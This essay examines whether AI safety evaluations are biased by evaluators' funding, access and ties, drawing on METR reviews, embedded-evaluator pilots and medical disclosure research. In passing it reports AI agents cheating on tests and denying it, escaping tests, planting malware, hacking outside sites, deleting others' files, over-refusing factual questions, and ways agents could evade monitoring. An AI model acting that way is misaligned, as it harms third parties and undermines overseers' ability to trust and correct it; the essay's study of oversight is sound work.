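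This is the best example in AI so far of the difference between a result and a conclusion. METR preferred a different conclusion based on Anthropic's own figures, not on a higher number from a better test. (The figure of 1.97 is separate from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.) In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was probably too high, so "not yet" was a fair statement of its best guess, but the public sentence left out that doubt.

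METR's view in November, that the risk was low but the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, points to a problem with such wording. A company that is slow to admit crossing the threshold can be right about the present danger and still lose the time the threshold was meant to provide.

So METR didn't reject Anthropic's estimate of the risk in any of these five reviews. In the last three, it mainly objected that the company had been too confident, had too little evidence, or had chosen too reassuring a description. A study that recorded only whether each side called the risk low would show no difference between them.

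### Tests by rivals, governments and Gray Swan

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings. Each had a commercial interest in finding fault with the other's models, much as the sugar industry had an interest in unfavourable reviews of sweeteners. If that interest determined the conclusions, each company should have made its own models look better than its rival's.

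Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but that they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini and refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

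The exchange is reassuring evidence that the two companies are willing to publish results that flatter a competitor, but it is less informative about how they evaluate their own models. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite.

Government institutes have no models to sell, but their tests are hard to compare with companies' system cards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that UK AISI published its test findings on four leading models without naming the models. Readers therefore could not compare the findings with those models' system cards.

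According to the same paper, outside evaluators have mostly tested models with their safeguards in place. If a company reports that the helpful-only version of its model scored 70% on dangerous biology questions, and a government institute reports 15% for the public version, the company will seem to have tested its model more harshly than the institute did.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that UK AISI gave hacking tasks to five of the most advanced models in July 2026. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. A company could still honestly report a low rate of cheating for one of those models, because the rate depends heavily on how tempting the tasks are. To find out whether the company's figure was too rosy, someone would have to test the model on both the company's tasks and the institute's under the same conditions.

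In August the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes agents built on both companies' models. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the day of the institute's announcement, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own models escaping from tests. The newly disclosed cases included an agent that faked identities to plant malware and one that broke into a real website. The company and the government reported the same kind of problem, and OpenAI's account wasn't obviously rosier.

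#### Gray Swan's tracker

The broadest set of outside results comes from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

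Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI labs, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, says Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

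Gray Swan's results don't clearly show favouritism. In a public competition it ran in November, attackers broke through the defences of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, the worst result of any model ranked. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra did best, at 0.3%. The ranking could reflect bias towards OpenAI, or OpenAI's models could really be the safest. Outsiders can't easily check, because Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that companies can't train their models on them.

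The tracker also contains only outside scores, with no company scores to compare them with. If OpenAI and Google had run the same 25 cheating scenarios themselves and published their results first, Gray Swan's figures would show whether the companies had scored their models too generously. The tracker does show how much models differ from one another. Comparing company reports on the best models with outside reports on the worst would therefore produce an enormous gap that had nothing to do with funding.

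### Bad news that companies publish themselves

None of the 16 industry-funded trials in the drinks study had an unfavourable conclusion. By contrast, many reports from AI companies contain findings that a company worried only about its image would leave out.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made its assessment of itself less favourable in two of four areas, according to a security blogger's account (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The two areas were misalignment and help with known chemical and biological weapons. In the second, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous material) had a gap that the company had not noticed for eleven months. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

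Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further failures that the company disclosed. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless and would make one of evaluators' most useful sources of evidence less reliable.

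A company loses little by disclosing news that would have come out anyway. If an agent breaks into a stranger's website, the owner may well find out and tell a journalist. The classifier gap is stronger evidence of candour, since outsiders would probably never have discovered it. Companies have also acted on bad news to their own disadvantage. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

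Dario Amodei has made a similar case for Anthropic. In a public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, he wrote that the company had seen "concerning results" when testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and had responded by building strong safeguards, which he argued were commercially costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the reply and thinks that some of the other sacrifices Amodei listed were partly forced on the company.

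A company can publish a bad result and still interpret it too kindly. One of Calvin's complaints concerned Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration may well explain how Claude could reach real targets. Whether it also explains why Claude attacked them is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in telling lawmakers who could regulate it that it did.

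These disclosures are strong evidence that AI companies don't hide everything unfavourable, but weaker evidence that they reach their overall conclusions honestly. After all the problems it described in August, Anthropic still didn't rate any of the four risks above "low". METR's later reviews suggest that the ratings for misalignment and automated research were probably right, but a company that had decided on "low" in advance could have published the same rating as an honest one.

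### Why these cases can't measure a funding effect

Anthropic chose to let METR review its reports. A company with more to hide could refuse outside review, so the available cases may come from the more candid companies. But people write about disagreements more often than agreements, which could make company reports seem worse than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Reviewers are also supposed to find faults. Medical journal referees criticise most of the papers they review, including those from universities that took no industry money. METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence would be a stronger sign of bias if METR had also reviewed a risk report on the same model by a team with no stake in it and found that report much better, but no such report exists.

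An outside review can also lead a company to change the report being reviewed. After its review in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. Someone who later compared only the final texts would find a smaller gap than METR originally saw.

The number of cases is also tiny. If outsiders would reject 40% of all company claims that a risk is low, METR would still accept five such claims in a row about once in 13 tries (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08). The five reviews also come from one reviewer and one company, and often concern successive versions of the same argument, so they are not the random sample of separate cases that this calculation assumes.

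### A study that could

A proper study would begin with a list of every public safety report on a set of comparable models, such as all the leading models released over two years. The list would need to be complete because researchers who pick the interesting reports will pick the ones that disagree. For each report, the researchers would record who ran the tests, which version of the model was tested, how long the testers had, and whether the company could edit the text.

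Some reports don't fit into either group. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR ran a few tests over ten working days but relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Counting this as an outside report could hide a real gap between company and outside evaluations. Reports that companies can edit would be better placed in their own group.

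The next step is to hide each report's source from the coders who classify it. An editor would have to remove the names and rewrite or cut any passage that reveals the source, such as a notice about redactions or a sentence about "our models." The coders should then guess where each report came from, and if they are usually right, the blinding has failed.

One group of coders would see only the results, and another only the conclusions. The coders reading conclusions would need to record at least the claimed level of risk and the stated confidence in that claim. Anthropic and METR differed mostly on confidence. Cotra points out that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk, so the coders would have to agree on definitions first, and some reports might be too vague to classify.

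The number of reports required depends on the size of the gap. If p₁ is the share of company reports with favourable conclusions and p₂ is the share of outside reports, a simple formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a gap that is there. If 75% of company reports and 50% of outside reports are favourable, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 55 reports in each group. Smaller gaps need many more:

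| Favourable company reports | Favourable outside reports | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 75% | 50% | 55 |
| 67% | 50% | 128 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |

The ratio in the third row is the same as in drug research, where company-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to have favourable conclusions. A study with 55 reports in each group would probably be too small to detect a gap of that size.

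The formula also applies only if the reports are independent. Reports from the same organisation usually aren't, because the same people write them from the same template. If each organisation supplied ten reports with a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 2.8 times as many reports (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 154 instead of 55. Gray Swan's 78 model reports would therefore add much less evidence than 78 reports from different evaluators.

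Comparing company and outside reports on the same models would avoid setting reports on good models against reports on bad ones. Suppose researchers found 40 models with both kinds of report, and the two reached the same conclusion about 25 of them. If the company report was more reassuring for 12 of the other 15 models and the outside report for three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

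Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the companies' financial interest had caused it, since their staff may know the models better. A small experiment could get closer to the cause. Researchers could remove the conclusions from company and outside reports, then ask several experts with no stake in the companies to write new ones from the results. The experts would be working from the same numbers as the original evaluators, so differences in testing skill wouldn't matter. If the experts consistently expressed more concern than the companies but no more than the outside evaluators, spin would be the most likely explanation. The experiment would cover only published results, so it couldn't detect tests that a company had left out.

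## Whether refusing company money makes an outside evaluator independent

An evaluator that refuses fees from AI companies, as METR does, still needs their permission to study unreleased models. It may also have other ties to them. Some evaluators accept donations from AI companies' employees, and one has an AI company among its investors.

### What evaluators receive from AI companies

Besides refusing fees, METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and people from Jane Street, a trading firm. UK AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. Having varied funders helps because an evaluator that offends one can turn to the others. The donation rule on METR's website covers employees but doesn't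 mention former employees or outside investors, who can have just as large a financial stake in a company's success.

METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges thinks METR could in principle resell these for many millions of dollars, and so doubts that refusing cash makes it independent. How much the tokens matter depends largely on how METR uses them. Few people would want METR to pay a company to test its model, just as a food inspector doesn't pay for the sausage she tests. Tokens for general research and engineering are more like a gift. METR has probably raised enough from donors to replace many of its free tokens if a company withdrew them, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model at any price.

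Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is more permissive about donations but states exactly what share of revenue they make up. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees provided 6%, all from their personal holdings and with no restrictions on its use. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. By November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them.

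The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for an AI company when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic shortly before donating wouldn't count, so the 38% total may understate how much of Transluce's income came from money made at AI companies.

Anthropic doesn't control what its employees do with their own money, but they may give less to an organisation that has just lowered the value of their shares. Few organisations could lose a third of their income without laying people off. Transluce also agreed in November to run an evaluation at OpenAI, where any bias could be against the company, because most of these donations came from a rival's employees. Transluce has to disclose such funding alongside its findings, but readers will have to guess which way the funding might have biased the results.

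Goodfire, another of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, is a business that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Goodfire's owners don't simply want OpenAI's money, but a company that OpenAI might one day buy has far more at stake in the relationship than any evaluation fee.

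Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an evaluator whose main job is to report to outsiders.

Apollo Research also sells a monitoring product called Watcher. If AI companies or their customers are potential buyers, Apollo has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it evaluates.

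### Shares, friends and the next job

In-house evaluators often have more money at stake than any outsider, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Suppose an Anthropic employee with $2 million in shares must rate a risk "low" or "moderate". If she thinks a "moderate" rating would delay a model and lower the share price by 3%, she would expect to lose $60,000 by giving it. She may never do this calculation, and a single rating will rarely move the price that much, but she would still have an incentive to find the reassuring evidence slightly more convincing.

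Some employees with shares argue that their friends and colleagues sway them far more than the shares do. They may be right, but this hardly helps the case for in-house evaluation, since in-house evaluators work with those colleagues. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the interest in the share price, because the charity will receive more if the price rises. Anthropic thinks outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but many of its own staff hold equity in Anthropic.

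Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in an AI developer, including through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. A similar rule for friendships would be much harder to write. Gyges, who doubts that METR's friendships would be acceptable in an audit, suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could commission this review now. It might disqualify some of the few people who know how to evaluate these models, but readers would know how close the ties are.

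Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies later. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company can usually expect much higher pay, and so has a reason to want to be liked there before applying. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from submitting a lenient report and joining the company a month later, but it has much less effect on someone who hopes for a job there in three years.

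### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an unpaid evaluator with unusually good access can study a company in detail, but that the company can still withhold information from everyone else. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse these data.

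Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

METR based part of its estimate on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. In its main analysis, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less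 closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The benchmark scores are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one. Most of the METR team still estimated about twice the old rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They had other evidence, only some of which readers can see.

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions, saying the details could help its competitors. METR could still disclose that evidence was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

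METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, on a question that divided METR's own team. METR accepted that readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is mildly reassuring, but he is one of the few people who can see the evidence, and he has an interest in how the public interprets it.

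METR's redactions used to be much smaller. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The redactions have probably grown because METR now sees more. An evaluator that reads training records and headcounts learns far more trade secrets than one that only questions a nearly finished model. If so, closer access will tend to make evaluators better informed but their published reports harder to check.

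Anthropic's redactions probably didn't bias the main finding, since METR controlled its own conclusions. But they could influence future work if evaluators start basing their arguments on evidence they expect to be able to publish, even when they find other evidence more persuasive.

The public would still know much less without METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies themselves. METR gave readers an outside estimate with its range of uncertainty, and described much of what they weren't allowed to see.

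### OpenAI's embedded pilots

Mowshowitz thought the pilots OpenAI announced on 16 November plainly fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He still welcomed them, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do this and it had chosen credible partners.

Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff can question a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve each team member and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

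METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful in principle but may be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about a company's internal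 systems will nearly always rest on something confidential.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If, for example, an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a week in June, Apollo could look for the gap in any logs it can access or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

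This rule makes some sense because the engineer could be wrong or joking. But a company with something to hide could keep it from readers either by declining to confirm the story or by limiting access to the logs.

#### How the terms compare with what evaluators asked for

Two months earlier, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. Some signatories work for organisations that would benefit if companies embedded more evaluators. Even so, the letter is a useful standard for judging the pilots because evaluators helped set it before OpenAI announced its terms.

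Transluce has described its agreement in enough detail for a comparison:

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps editorial control | Transluce has editorial control, subject to the limits on publication below |
| No payment depends on the findings | OpenAI pays nothing except for computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
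| Evaluators can speak promptly and freely to the board | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation | The published terms contain no such protection |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's |

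OpenAI comes closest to the letter on money and furthest from it on access and publication. The committee's right to the full findings is still valuable, because someone with authority over the company will at least read the parts that the public can't. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction, because outsiders can test a released model themselves but have no other way to learn about one that OpenAI hasn't released.

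The letter calls for evaluators to refuse only fees that depend on what they find. It also calls for them to have no other significant commercial business with AI companies, which could be a problem for Goodfire. A later payment can depend on an evaluator's findings even if the contract doesn't mention them. If a company hires an evaluator for one model and is free to choose a different one for the next, both sides know that a pleasant experience makes a second contract more likely.

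Unpaid evaluators face the same pressure over access. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report before it knows how much access OpenAI will give it for the next one.

The need to keep access can influence evaluators who care only about safety. An evaluator who thinks a harsh sentence might lead the company to cut off her team's access can sincerely believe that a milder one will let the team catch more problems next year. She may be right, but readers of this year's report will still get a more reassuring account than she would have written if her access had been secure.

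#### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss what is going wrong. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

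OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, described the access as deep and focused on its most sensitive tools and models. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, since Slack messages could contain personal matters and customers' secrets. But a published standard already existed, since the September letter had asked for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

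The evaluators have been open about the limits. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted a pilot with less. It calls the project a step "towards" embedded evaluation and insisted on the right to explain the restrictions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The evaluators may have judged that some access was better than none, which is often sensible for one evaluator. But if every evaluator accepts limited access, the company has little reason to offer more.

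### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and three dismissals at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely they can. The company fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

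The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something accurate and important, and a company can enforce that rule without wanting to hide a danger. Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the researchers disclosed or whether OpenAI punishes similar breaches unrelated to safety.

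Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from the firings that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took them as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral, but the risk he describes exists whichever account of the firings is right. An OpenAI engineer who reads that three colleagues lost their jobs, one of them apparently over his dealings with METR, will think harder before answering METR's next question.

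OpenAI did not, however, stop METR from publishing embarrassing findings later the same month. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring and disclosed that reinforcement learning runs had no such monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, and has agreed in principle to another test. This seems more like the behavior of a company that accepts criticism through channels it controls and punishes disclosures outside them than of one determined to silence its evaluators, though OpenAI would say it was only protecting confidential information.

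### What a harsh report proves

METR has criticized both OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic, which shows that an evaluator can publish harsh findings about a company it depends on for access. These criticisms were substantive. In May, for example, METR supported its objections to Anthropic's staff survey with its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

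Such reports can't show how much harsher they would have been if METR's access had been secure. They also come only from evaluators that companies invited, and a company could choose not to invite an evaluator it expected to be unbearable.

A company can also affect what an honest evaluator finds by deciding where it may look. Suppose three of ten parts of a company's work have serious problems, and an evaluator has time to examine four parts. If it chooses at random, it has a five in six chance of finding at least one problem. Now suppose the company knows about two of the three problems and cites trade secrets to keep the evaluator out of those areas. The evaluator chooses four of the other eight at random, and its chance of finding a problem falls to one in two. If it does find the third problem, it may publish a scathing report, and many readers will take the criticism as a sign that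 it was free to look anywhere.

Evaluators who report every refused request make this harder, because readers would learn that two areas were closed. Readers still would not know whether the company closed them to protect trade secrets or to hide the problems, but they could treat the report's favourable findings with more caution.

Reporting refusals doesn't help with questions that nobody thought to ask. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with no company money, no friends at OpenAI and the right to publish everything would still have missed it if they saw only that version.

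Von Arx's complaint about restricted conversations matters for the same reason. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Transluce can publish a list of everything it asked for and didn't get, but the list will omit anything its staff didn't know to request.

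## Whether disclosing conflicts of interest reduces bias

Evaluators mostly respond to concerns about their financial interests, friendships and job prospects by disclosing them. Disclosure could reduce bias by warning readers, who would then rely less on conflicted work, or by deterring researchers from taking on conflicts they would be embarrassed to admit. It could also create a record that others can later use to check whether conflicted researchers reach different conclusions. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and psychology laboratories, and it is strongest that disclosure makes this later checking possible.

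### What researchers leave out

Disclosing conflicts of interest can only reduce bias if researchers do it. Teimouri and colleagues found that of the 63 meat studies that declared industry funding, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest. The other 30 named the funder elsewhere in the paper. Teimouri and colleagues suggest that these researchers may not have thought of sponsorship as a relevant conflict.

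The published counts allow a rough comparison between the 33 industry-funded studies that declared a conflict and the 30 that did not. Across all 500 studies, 40 declared a conflict involving the meat industry, and 23 of those favoured meat, so at most 23 of the 33 funded studies that declared a conflict were favourable (70%). Since 47 of the 63 funded studies were favourable, at least 24 of the 30 that declared no conflict were favourable (80%). That difference could easily be chance. But a reader who checked only the conflict statements would have missed nearly half of the industry-funded studies, and those were no less favourable to meat than the funded studies that declared a conflict.

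In another 99 studies, Teimouri and colleagues couldn't tell whether the authors had industry ties. About 23% of these favoured meat, compared with 9% of the studies with no ties, as you would expect if some of the 99 had undeclared ties.

Researchers can check declarations properly only when someone else has recorded the payments. In 2007 a legal settlement forced five American makers of artificial hips and knees to publish what they paid surgeons. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009) compared these payments with what the surgeons had declared at a large orthopaedic conference. The surgeons declared 79% of the payments directly related to their presentations, but only about half of the others. They seem to have decided for themselves which payments mattered, and surgeons who have taken a company's money are badly placed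 to judge that.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Readers react to conflicts of interest when they notice them. In *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?*, Chaudhry, Schroter and colleagues (2002) sent 300 BMJ readers a short paper about pain from shingles. Half of the copies listed the authors as employees and shareholders of a company, and the other half declared no competing interests. Readers who saw the conflict found the paper less important and less believable.

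A later experiment, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), tested whether readers discount conflicted research sensibly. It gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the stated funder was a company than when it was the US government's National Institutes of Health (odds ratio 0.52). At that ratio, if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would after an industry-funded one.

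The doctors marked down industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trial was rigorous or sloppy. This is a reasonable response to spin or hidden results, which can also affect well-designed trials. But it gives companies less reason to run better trials, because they get little credit for them.

Readers of AI evaluations have a harder problem, because nobody knows how much to discount a conflicted team's findings. Suppose half of all new models are safe enough to release. An independent team rates the risk "low" for 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones, so a model it rates "low" has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, chance of being safe. A conflicted team rates the risk "low" for 95% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones, so the chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. A reader who knew these rates could adjust exactly, but a disclosure only identifies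 which team wrote the report. Since nobody has measured the error rates of AI evaluators, the reader has to guess whether to lower the estimate by two percentage points or by twenty.

Expert reviewers may not adjust their judgments at all when they learn of a conflict. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a journal of emergency medicine. Some reviewers received the authors' full disclosures with the manuscript and others didn't. The disclosures made no detectable difference to how the reviewers rated the papers. Perhaps the reviewers assumed that everyone in medicine has some conflict, or thought they could detect any bias by reading carefully.

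### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known argument against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

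| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators went about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with $3 when they didn't. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which more than cancelled the extra $3 the estimators took off. Disclosure therefore benefited the advisers at the expense of the estimators it was supposed to protect.

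Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel that, having given fair warning, they are free to put their own interests first.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Someone reading an evaluation alone is therefore unlikely to feel much of this pressure, but an official who meets the evaluators every month might.

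Later experiments found more benefit from disclosure. In the coin study, advisers could not refuse their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept one, and many more refused when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure could make advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers to put the client first.

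Unlike the coin advisers, AI evaluators publish repeatedly under their own names, and other people can test some of their claims. They can also refuse some conflicts. These differences should help limit bias. But an evaluator who discloses a company's right to redact can't then refuse that condition, because the company won't grant access without it. For conflicts like this, the original experiment is closer to the real situation than the later ones.

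### What payment registers changed

Since 2014 the US government has published nearly every payment that drug and device companies make to doctors, in a database called Open Payments. Few patients use it. In a national survey by Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues (2017), about 12% of people knew that this information was public, and only 5% knew whether their own doctor had received a payment.

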